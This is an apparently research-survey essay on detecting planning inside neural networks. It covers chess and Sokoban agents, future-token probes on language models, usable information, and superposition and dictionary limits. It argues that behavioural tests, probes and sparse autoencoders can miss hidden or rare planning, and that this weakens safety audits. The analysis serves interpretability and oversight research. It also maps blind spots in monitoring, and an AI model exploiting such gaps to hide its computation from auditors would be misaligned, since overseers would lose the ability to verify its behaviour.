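They then repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's destination square again had an outsized effect. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In one forgotten mate-in-two, Leela gave the winning move a probability of only 5.8%, and zeroing that weight cut this to 1.0%, so look-ahead had been supporting the winning move even though Leela rated another move higher.

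In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention step, which leaves only the final MLP to displace it. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead. The researchers explain this as a learned general preference for safe play, which helps Leela in ordinary games but overrides look-ahead in these positions.

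To test this, they steered Leela at layer 13 in a direction that weakens its preference for moves that reduce the opponent's threats. They had computed the direction from ordinary games, not puzzles. With steering, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

That figure probably overstates how often Leela had already found the solution but failed to output it. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also led Leela to solve 34.4% of those for which no layer had produced the solution. Winning moves in puzzles are often aggressive, so making Leela more aggressive will help even when it hasn't found the solution. The patching and probe results don't depend on the steering and are better evidence that Leela looked ahead.

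A purely behavioural test would have misread these positions. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, about half of them in two moves, and a tester could have taken the failure to find such short forced mates as evidence that the network has no look-ahead at all. A failure in behaviour therefore does not show that the mechanism is missing. This matters for any safety argument that cites poor scores on planning tasks, because a modest change to the network, like this steering, could make a hidden ability visible.

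### Behavioural signs of planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network for this game called a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC). It learns by trial and error, and its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. Its layers run several times before each move and carry a memory from one move to the next.

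Guez and colleagues argued from the network's behaviour that it plans. It learned from relatively little data, coped with different numbers of boxes, and solved more levels when given extra time. Researchers give it extra time by repeatedly presenting the opening position and ignoring the moves it proposes. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own copy and report in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) that six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7%.

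Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this evidence is inconclusive, because complicated heuristics could produce the same behaviour. The test with extra time can also miss planning. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a second network that has no memory between moves, so it can't benefit from seeing the same position again, but they report that it contains a plan representation that affects its actions.

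### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They turned this definition into a three-step procedure:

1. Train probes to look for concepts that a planner would need.
2. Watch how the decoded plan develops, and whether the agent drops or improves bad plans.
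3. Change the plan inside the network and see whether the behaviour follows.

The first step used two concepts, each tied to a single square of the board. One is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, and the other is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Either can also take the value "never". Linear probes with only 160 weights, applied to the activations for one square, did far better than probes given the raw board. Adding the activations for the eight surrounding squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan square by square.

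Planning is much easier to look for in networks that play Sokoban or chess than in language models. These networks' activations form a map of the board, and researchers can work out from the rules of the game what a plan must contain. A language model's activations form no such map, and nobody has a list of everything it might plan.

In the second step, Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board. Paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In one example, a path ran into an obstacle and a longer route replaced it. This evidence is qualitative. The third step supplied the causal evidence, because changing the representations made the agent form and carry out plans the researchers had chosen.

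Bush and colleagues ran those interventions on 200 simple levels they had designed by hand, adding the probe's direction to the activations. On standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues instead raised the chosen direction to a set strength and cancelled the competing directions on the same square. They say they needed this more precise edit to see causal effects on those levels. Someone who had used only the original method there could have concluded that the plan has no influence on the agent.

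The choice of concept mattered even more. The table shows how well four of the probes predicted the future, and how often changing the network through each probe changed the agent's action as intended. The F1 score measures accuracy, penalising both false predictions and missed ones. The best-case column counts an attempt as a success if at least one of the alternative directions worked.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
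|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, in a network of only 1.29 million weights. The probe for the agent's own moves, an obvious thing to test first, was fairly accurate but had a causal effect of 7.1%. A team that tested only the agent's moves might have concluded that the network contains information about them without using it.

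When the network is tested also matters, because its plan is poor at the start of a level and improves over the first few steps. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore excluded the first five steps of each level from their probe data. They also noticed that the agent often walks in a circle before touching any box, although every step reduces its reward. During these circles the F1 score of the decoded plan rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at matching times in other levels. When they made the network wait six steps before acting, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The circles seem to give the network more time to compute, and a probe that read it only on the first step would have tested the plan when it was least accurate.

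### A comparison mechanism that the first study missed

Taufeeque and colleagues also concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They trained a probe to find a value for each plan, but it failed, and they found no sign of several plans present at once. The benefit of extra time on a level also didn't track the amount of work that A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it. They acknowledged that the network might search using a different heuristic, and that the rest of their evidence fitted either search or the repeated improvement of one plan by heuristics.

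A year later, members of the same group studied the same network without probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) manually inspected all 96 channels of the network's hidden state, each a grid with one number per square of the board. They found that 59 channels represent paths. For instance, a high number at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

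To check this, the researchers erased what individual channels had carried over from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the channels for the agent's own moves changed its action in 53.2% of cases, compared with at most 20.7% for edits made with the earlier probe. The probe had understated the information's influence, which the researchers attribute to probes also putting weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

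Since single channels hold the paths, the weights between channels show how the network builds them. Some weights extend a path by one square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it so that another can replace it. When the researchers forced these numbers to be positive, the path survived in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves, but only 48.9% for channels that hold imminent ones.

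The network also has a mechanism for choosing between paths. Where two routes for a box compete at a square, the channels for the two directions suppress each other until only the stronger remains active. On a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but soon only one was. After the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. So the network holds alternatives at the same time and has a way to decide between them, although the first study had looked for both of these features and hadn't found them.

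The later paper also suggests why the value probe failed. The closest thing the network has to a value is the strength of a path's activations, which does not depend on the path's length, even though every step reduces the reward. The network usually chooses short routes only because they connect to the target sooner. When the researchers started it with two partial routes, each two squares short of the target, it chose the 13-step route over the 7-step one. The earlier probe was probably designed to detect a more conventional value than the one the network uses.

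Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this makes the network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that is itself an optimizer. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, call it a concrete example of one. The network generates alternatives and selects among them. It evaluates them crudely, by how strongly a path has formed and whether it has hit an obstacle, so someone with a strict definition of search could still object, but the dispute would now be about the definition. In 2024 the researchers had missed the mechanism, although they had every weight, unlimited access to the network and complete knowledge of the game's rules. One miss doesn't establish a miss rate, but these conditions were far more favourable than any that an auditor of a large language model can expect.

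The later account still doesn't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes the plan. The researchers found path channels and the same kinds of connections in four more networks they trained separately, but they have not tested other designs in this way. In the network they know best, 21 of the 96 channels have no label. The paper describes these as not very useful, but anyone claiming that the network does no planning beyond what the researchers found would have to explain those channels too.

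## What it shows when a probe finds no future states

The Sokoban network chooses between paths, yet the value probe that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on it failed. The network may not represent value, or it may represent value in a form that the probe can't read. Researchers who probe language models for upcoming words have reported similar failures, which are even harder to interpret.

### Training and scoring a probe

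To build a probe for upcoming words, a researcher runs a language model on many passages. At each position, the researcher records the activation vector *h* from one layer and the token that the model writes *k* positions later. A linear probe gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h* plus a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

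*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Training adjusts the weights *W* and the constants *b* to lower the probe's log loss, which is the average of −log *p* over the tokens that actually appeared. The language model stays fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new passages and compares its accuracy with a baseline that doesn't use the activations, such as always guessing the most common tokens.

A linear probe works well if the model stores the upcoming word as a direction in its activations. A nonlinear probe first passes *h* through a layer of its own neurons, so it can combine activations before it scores the tokens. (The probe that read Leela's third move had a different form again, because it compared the vectors at two squares.)

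### Why a strong enough probe always succeeds

Under greedy decoding, a language model always writes its most probable next token, so the prompt determines its whole continuation. Anyone with the prompt and the weights could find the hundredth token by running the model a hundred times. Any activations from which one could recover the prompt therefore also determine the hundredth token. Together, the activations at all positions and layers are enough to recover the prompt, since the lowest layer is little more than a list of its tokens.

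Without random sampling, a model's activations determine every later word, so a probe powerful enough to imitate the model could predict those words even if the model never planned anything. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations lose nothing about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Sampling tokens at random changes little, because the activations still determine the probabilities of the later words.

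A single vector, from one layer at one position, may have lost part of the prompt. But if a researcher probed the vector for that part and didn't find it, the result would be ambiguous in the same way, because the probe might have missed information that was there.

When a probe finds no upcoming words in a full set of activations, the result only means that this kind of probe, with this much training, could not extract the information that is there.

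### Information that a given probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) show how to make this exact in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They use the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Claude Shannon's theory of information, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But a reader who can't break the code can get almost no information from them.

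Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family *V* of predictors, such as all linear probes. For activations *X* and a future token or move *Y*, the lowest average log loss that the family can reach is

*H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y* | *X*) = inf<sub>*f* ∈ *V*</sub> E[−log *f*[*X*](*Y*)]

where *f*[*X*](*Y*) is the probability that predictor *f* gives to the true answer after seeing *X*. The usable information is the amount by which seeing the activations lowers this loss:

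*I*<sub>*V*</sub>(*X* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y* | ∅) − *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y* | *X*)

The symbol ∅ means that the predictor gets no input and can only learn how common each answer is. Usable information equals Shannon's mutual information if *V* contains every possible predictor, but if *V* contains only linear probes, it can be close to zero even when the mutual information is large. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) says this can happen when the encoding is highly nonlinear.

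Computation cannot add Shannon information to a set of activations, but it can add usable information, as decrypting a message does. If a linear probe predicts a future move badly from early layers and well from later ones, the network has done some of the computation needed to find that move between those layers. The most informative baseline for a planning probe is therefore a probe from the same family that sees only the prompt or the board. If the planning probe does no better than this baseline, the network has not made the future any easier for that family to predict.

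The definition refers to the best probe in the family, but a researcher has only the one that training produced. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. The bound shrinks as the number of examples grows, typically in proportion to one over the square root of that number, but it is larger for more flexible families. A flexible probe may therefore find no future states just because it had too little training data.

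### A move stored as two bits

A linear probe can fail completely even in a small example. Suppose a network's activations hold two independent bits, *a* and *b*, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The network's next move is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

For a choice between two moves, a linear probe is a logistic regression. It computes *w*<sub>1</sub>*a* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*b* + *c* and converts the result into a probability that the move is 1. With all three numbers at zero, the probability is always one half. Raising *w*<sub>1</sub> changes the prediction only in the two cases where *a* is 1. The move is 1 in one of these and 0 in the other, so a small increase lowers the loss in the first as much as it raises the loss in the second. The same holds for *w*<sub>2</sub>, and for *c* across all four cases. The loss is therefore flat when all three numbers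 are zero, and because it is a bowl-shaped function of them, this is its only minimum.

The best logistic probe therefore has zero weights and predicts no better than chance. Its log loss is one bit, the same as without the activations, so the linearly usable information is zero. The Shannon information is one bit, because *a* and *b* together determine the move.

(Another linear rule, guessing 1 unless both bits are 0, would be right in three cases out of four. Training doesn't select it, because every nonzero setting of the weights has a higher log loss. This is a good reason to report both loss and accuracy.)

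A two-layer probe needs only two hidden units. The first computes *a* + *b*, and the second computes *a* + *b* − 1 but outputs zero if the result is negative.

| *a* | *b* | First unit | Second unit | First minus twice the second | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fifth column matches the move every time. An MLP layer inside a transformer has the same form as this probe, so a network could store a planned move this way and read it back in one step without any linear probe detecting it.

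But the two-layer probe's success doesn't show that the network has a plan. The bits might be the network's encoding of a move it has already chosen. They might also be two facts about the board that the network hasn't yet combined, in which case the probe computed the move. In both cases the linear probe fails and the two-layer probe succeeds, so these results don't distinguish between them.

### Control tasks and the choice of probe

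Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a language network that predates the current large models, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in ELMo's training would have led it to represent these labels, so a probe could only learn them by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

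| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

On real labels the three probes perform almost equally well, but the large nonlinear one can also learn nearly any labels it is given. In a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a nonlinear probe did slightly better on the random version than on the real one.

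These results have encouraged researchers to use simple probes. That is sensible for avoiding false alarms but not for arguing that a network has no plan, because a simple probe misses any encoding it can't express, such as the exclusive-or. A null result from one is therefore weak evidence. A null result from a powerful probe would be much stronger evidence, but such a probe may well predict the future from the prompt's contents on its own. Researchers will then get few null results, and after each success they will need another experiment to find out whether the network or the probe made the prediction.

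Control tasks can't settle this on their own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike the real task. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on its sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so pure memorization is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

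A control is more useful if it targets a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the researchers trained probes to predict which activations from a written chain of thought would lead to success when patched in. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. As a control, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The probes trained on the real labels scored higher by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination. A probe for planned words could also score well by detecting position, since the last word of a line of verse is easier to guess near the end of the line.

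### Reading several words ahead

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested in *Future Lens* how well a single activation vector in GPT-J-6B, a language model with six billion weights, predicts tokens beyond the next one. Besides using linear probes, they moved the vector into an unrelated prompt and let the model continue from there. The most successful version used a prompt of ten vectors trained to bring out the later tokens. At its best layers, it predicted the token after next with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that guesses each token from the one before it.

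The linear probes did clearly worse on the same vectors, so a team that had used only those probes would have underestimated what the vectors contain. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the trained prompt could use GPT-J's own later layers and was also given the token in between. If a vector from "Madison Square Garden is located in" encodes only "New", the model may still be able to predict "York" once "New" is in its input. The test also used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are probably easier than average.

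Even if a model's activations predict later words, this may be a side effect of predicting the next one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because later positions will need it, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. In the "breadcrumbs" explanation, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help later too.

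To separate pre-caching (computing information specifically for later predictions) from breadcrumbs (information computed for the current prediction that also helps later ones), "Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" trains transformers so that errors at later positions cannot influence what the network learns to compute at earlier ones. This "myopic" training does not reward pre-caching. If a myopic network performs much worse than a normally trained one, pre-caching must matter for the task.

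They first built a task that calls for pre-caching. Each position receives a random number *x*. The correct output is usually *x*, but with probability *p* it is the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten positions. A two-layer transformer does best if it computes each sine when the number arrives and adds the sines up later. The normally trained networks learned to do this. Even at *p* = 1%, where each sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed, the normal network had a loss of 0.096 and the myopic one had a loss of 1.10. Always answering zero would give a loss of 1.26.

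Wu and colleagues also used linear probes to confirm that the normal network stores the sine. They chose the sine because *x* and sin(10*x*) have almost no linear correlation, so a linear probe could not have computed the sine from *x*. This avoids the problem with the two-bit example, where a successful probe might have done the computation itself. But they could ensure this only because they designed the task, and nobody can guarantee the same for an upcoming word in ordinary prose.

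In natural language, Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in small models like GPT-2, but a non-negligible amount in the larger Pythia 2.8B. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained linear probes to read up to five tokens ahead in Gemma 2. The more a feature looked pre-cached, the less the probes relied on it. The paper presents this as strong evidence that look-ahead in language models comes from breadcrumbs rather than implicit planning.

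That conclusion goes too far if planning means representing a later word and using it to choose earlier ones. A model that writes "an" because it is about to write "accountant" is planning in this sense, as Hanna and Ameisen argue. But its representation of "accountant" also helps it predict the very next token, so it would be a breadcrumb under Wu and colleagues' distinction, and myopic training could produce it. A stored sine, on the other hand, is pre-cached but doesn't represent any future output. A lack of pre-caching is therefore weak evidence against planning. Wu and colleagues add that if a myopic network does as well as a normal one, this shows that the task can be done without pre-caching but is little evidence of how any particular model does it.

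### Probes that scored near the baseline

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) report a more direct null result. They trained a model with over 300 million weights on sentences from an artificial grammar, then gave two-layer probes its activations from every layer and position of a sentence's opening. The probes did clearly better than random guessing only when predicting the immediate next token.

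The researchers prefer a measure of their own. They train one auxiliary network to compress all the activations from the opening into one of 256 codes, and another to compress the final activations behind each later token into one of 64. They then estimate the mutual information between the two codes from how often they occur together. On the same grammar, the mutual information also fell quickly, dropping to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens in their smaller main model. The larger model showed the same rapid decline. Both methods indicate that the opening carries little information about distant tokens, although the signal disappeared immediately with the probes and only gradually with the codes.

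Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found evidence of a longer horizon in another task, in which a model had to write a path through a small graph. When the path had two intermediate nodes, the codes shared more information with the second than with the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal. But they describe probe results only for the grammar, so they haven't shown that their measure detects a plan that probes miss.

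The probes' null result is hard to interpret. A typical input had almost 400,000 numbers, and the researchers attribute the inconclusive results partly to this size. They argue that the results from two-layer probes set an upper limit on what linear probes could extract. This holds for the best possible probe of each type, but training on such large inputs may not find those probes.

They also object to usable information itself. If one measures usable information about a quantity, such as a future activation, using linear regression at a fixed noise level, multiplying that quantity by 10 multiplies the result by 100, although the network hasn't changed. This is a good reason not to compare such values across targets. The problem doesn't affect probes for words or moves, which are labels and have no scale.

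The codes can also miss a plan, because the compression keeps whatever helps to rebuild the activations and could easily discard a plan that takes up only a small part of them. One of 256 codes can carry at most eight bits, and the activations reconstructed from the code for the grammar's openings were off by 47% on average. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues checked their method on activations they had assigned to variables with known mutual information. It ranked every case correctly, but they use it only for comparisons and not as an absolute measure of planning.

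Ma and Rui obtained a cleaner null result. They had three large open models continue 1,200 passages of ordinary text, then trained linear probes on 1,000 of the passages to predict tokens at various distances. On the other 200, accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, it was indistinguishable from that of a baseline based only on token frequency, at every layer of all three models. They conclude that such representations of future words don't occur in general text.

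As a positive control, the researchers used linear probes and the same number of examples to predict a couplet's rhyme word from the preceding line break, on average eight tokens earlier. The probes were far more accurate than on ordinary text, so they can evidently detect a word that far ahead when the model encodes it strongly enough.

However, the null result supports a narrower claim than the conclusion drawn from it. The probe tested only for linear encodings of individual tokens, with results averaged over all positions. The network could still plan the topic of the next sentence, encode a plan nonlinearly, or plan a specific word at a few positions in each passage.

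### Readable information that the model may not use

Probes can also find information about the future that a model has stored but doesn't use. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained simple probes on activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes could predict features of the whole response, including its length, the number of reasoning steps, a character in a story and the answer to a multiple-choice question. Dong and colleagues describe this as planning.

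Hanna and Ameisen tested one of these cases. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A small nonlinear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt could predict which of the four most common animals would appear. For Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also studied, the probe's F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first.

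They then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept its original one, so the information the probe had found made little difference to what the model wrote.

This doesn't prove that the models had no plan. Hanna and Ameisen note that the swap worked better in Llama-3 8B than in the others, and that several features might contribute to the choice. The swap also left the rest of the prompt untouched, so the model could still have used anything it had stored at earlier positions. Their second argument is that the words before the animal were generic. In "a small, curious fox", nothing before "fox" is specific to foxes. That counts against backward planning in these stories, regardless of the patching results.

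Researchers should use patching after a failed probe as well as after a successful one, because patching a whole vector transfers everything it contains, including information that isn't encoded linearly.

### What a convincing null would report

A convincing null result needs a positive control that resembles the planning in question. Tests on couplets show that a probe can read a strongly encoded rhyme word, but not that it would detect a faint or rare plan. A team could measure the probe's sensitivity by adding a known signal for a later word to the activations at a small share of positions, retraining the probe, and lowering the share until the probe no longer detects the signal. Encoding the signal as an exclusive-or of two features would test whether the nonlinear probes work.

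The team should also report results from several families of probes, ranging from linear probes to probes at least as large as one of the network's own MLP layers, each with a matching probe that sees only the prompt. If probe accuracy is still rising as the team adds training data, it is too early to conclude that the result is null.

A confidence interval should account for observations that are not independent. Ma and Rui's test on ordinary text covered about 21,000 tokens, which gave a 95% interval of about half a percentage point either way. But the tokens came from only 200 passages, and tokens from the same passage are not independent. Counting each passage as a single observation would widen the interval to around five points either way, at an accuracy of 20%. The correct figure lies between the two. In their patching experiments, Ma and Rui grouped samples by prompt pair for this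 reason.

From the same numbers, a team can calculate the smallest effect it would probably have detected. With a baseline accuracy *b* and *n* independent test cases, an improvement has an 80% chance of reaching significance at the usual 5% level if it is at least about

2.8 × √(*b*(1 − *b*)/*n*)

For a baseline accuracy of 20%, the smallest detectable improvement is 0.8 percentage points with 21,000 independent cases and 7.9 points with 200. If a plan always let the probe identify the later token, it would have to be present at about 1% of positions to be detectable with 21,000 cases, and at about 10% with 200. These percentages would be higher if the probe could read the plan only some of the time.

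A model that planned a specific word once in every thousand positions would pass either test, because an average over ordinary text would hide the planning. To find rare planning, a team has to probe inputs on which a plan would help, as Jenner and colleagues did by choosing hard chess puzzles.

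## Planning spread across overlapping features

A probe can only test for a quantity that someone chose in advance, but a feature dictionary lists whatever features its training finds in a network. Researchers then label these features by looking at the inputs that activate them. If they found no planning feature in the whole list, they might conclude that the network doesn't plan.

That conclusion could be wrong even if the list were complete, because a plan can consist of features that have no obvious connection to planning. In the Sokoban network, the plan is a pattern of box directions across the whole board, and no single direction looks like a plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a poor plan on the network by editing one square, the network usually went back to a better plan once they stopped editing. They suggest that the other squares still held information that contradicted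 the edit.

The list is also unlikely to be complete. Networks seem to represent many more features than they have neurons by overlapping the features, which is called superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied very small networks that have to store several features in fewer dimensions. The network multiplies a list of feature strengths *f* by a matrix *W* to get a shorter vector *x*, then tries to recover the strengths from it:

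*x* = *Wf*, *f*′ = ReLU(*W*<sup>T</sup>*x* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a list of constants, which can be zero here.

Three features can't all be at right angles in two dimensions, but they can point 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The network reads a feature's strength by taking the dot product of *x* with that feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with the other two, so every active feature lowers the readings of the others by half its own strength. This effect is called interference, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes it as the distortion that comes with greater capacity.

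| Active features | Stored vector | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second, both at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| First at 1, second at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three, at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, its reading matches its strength. When two are active at full strength, each reads as half strength. If one is at full strength and the other is weak, the weak one doesn't show up in the readings, although the vector still contains it. Someone who knew the three feature directions, and knew that at most two features were active, could calculate both strengths exactly from the vector. When all three features are equally active, they cancel, and nobody could recover their strengths.

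Superposition therefore works well only if features are rarely active together. If each of the three features were active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more would be active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000.

### Computing with overlapping features

The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a network could store an enormous number of features. But a planner also has to compute with them, for example by combining "the pawn recaptures" and "the rook can reach h4" into "checkmate".

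*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple version of this problem, in which a network computes the AND of every pair of *m* features. The AND of two features is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair to compute ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1). For 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons.

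Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, and the neuron activates only if at least two features in its subset are active. Averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both features of a particular pair gives the AND of that pair. Other active features will activate some of these neurons by accident, but the average stays accurate if few features are active at once. The number of neurons needed grows roughly as *m*<sup>2/3</sup>, even if the input features overlap. No neuron represents any one pair, so inspecting the neurons individually would not reveal the ANDs, although the network computes all of them.

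These results describe what happens as *m* becomes very large. In the simplest construction, where the inputs don't overlap, the number of neurons grows as the eighth power of the logarithm of *m*. For 1,000 features, that factor alone is about 5 million with natural logarithms, about ten times as many neurons as using one per pair. Hänni and colleagues prove that computation in superposition is possible and that wide enough networks with random weights very probably already represent the ANDs, but they do not prove that a trained network of practical size works this way.

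Experiments with trained networks are still small. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a network on the pairwise AND task with few neurons and found a dense circuit, in which every neuron contributes to every output. In another toy model, researchers disagree about whether the network computes in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues concluded in 2025 that it probably doesn't, while *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that it probably does if training penalizes large errors more heavily. If experts can't agree about a toy model with a known task, ruling out a spread-out computation in a language model will be very hard.

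The number of weights in a network also limits how many features it can compute. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) derive this limit by counting. Suppose a network must be able to rearrange *m* features into any order, given the right weights. There are *m*! orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log<sub>2</sub>(*m*!) bits, or roughly *m* log<sub>2</sub> *m*. A layer with *n* neurons has about *n*<sup>2</sup> weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, *n*<sup>2</sup> must grow at least as fast as *m* log *m*. Adler and Shavit prove similar limits for pairwise ANDs and for networks that sometimes make mistakes. For these problems, *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of *n*<sup>2</sup>/log *n* features, far fewer than they can store.

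This limit and the cost of interference do not rule out a hidden planner. If we ignore the constants, the limit for 1,000 neurons is about 100,000 features, and the Sokoban network plans with 59 channels. A capacity limit would help rule out a planner only if a network needed nearly all of its capacity for computations that researchers had already identified.

Interference is a better argument against a planner that runs all the time, because its features would often interfere with others, creating training pressure to make their directions overlap less. It is a poor argument against a planner that runs on one input in 100,000, which would cause almost no interference. Rare planning is also the most important kind to rule out in a safety argument. Errors don't have to build up over several steps, either. Hänni and colleagues describe layers that correct them, and Adler and Shavit's construction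 makes no errors as long as few features are active.

### How a dictionary decides what to keep

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. For an activation vector *h*, it computes a long list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and uses them to rebuild the vector:

*f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>e</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>e</sub>), *ĥ* = *W*<sub>d</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>d</sub>

In the standard version, training lowers the sum of the squared error and a penalty on the total strength of the active features:

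loss = |*h* − *ĥ*|<sup>2</sup> + *λ*(*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> + …)

The penalty weight *λ* controls how few features the dictionary uses at once. A transcoder is similar, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and approximates the layer's output, so its features describe a step of computation. Both leave a remainder, the difference between the true vector and the rebuilt one.

The loss explains why weak features end up in the remainder. Suppose the network contains a feature with strength *a*, whose direction doesn't overlap with any other. If the dictionary represents it with strength *f*, the feature adds (*a* − *f*)<sup>2</sup> + *λf* to the loss. The best choice is *f* = *a* − *λ*/2, or zero if *a* is less than *λ*/2. The dictionary therefore leaves out every feature weaker than *λ*/2, even one that determines the network's next action, because this loss doesn't depend on what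 a feature does to the output. (Some variants do take the output into account.)

A planning computation could have a large total effect even if each of its features fell below this threshold. With *λ* = 0.3, the threshold is 0.15. A plan stored as a single feature of strength 1 would appear in the dictionary at strength 0.85. If the network spread the plan over 100 features at right angles to each other, each with strength 0.1, the combined vector would have the same length, but the dictionary would leave out all 100. Later layers could still use the plan, because a neuron can add up many small inputs. The dictionary could learn the sum of the 100 features as one feature if they always appeared together, but not if each plan used a different selection from several thousand features.

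Rare features have a similar problem, because a dictionary has limited room. Leaving out a feature that has strength 1 at one position in 100,000 adds 0.00001 to the average squared error. Leaving out one with strength 0.5 at one position in 100 adds 0.0025, which is 250 times as much. If the dictionary has room for only one, training will favour the common one.

### What real dictionaries leave out

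Anthropic's researchers found about 12 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier language model. Adler and Shavit quote the researchers on how complete this list was: "We think it's quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short."

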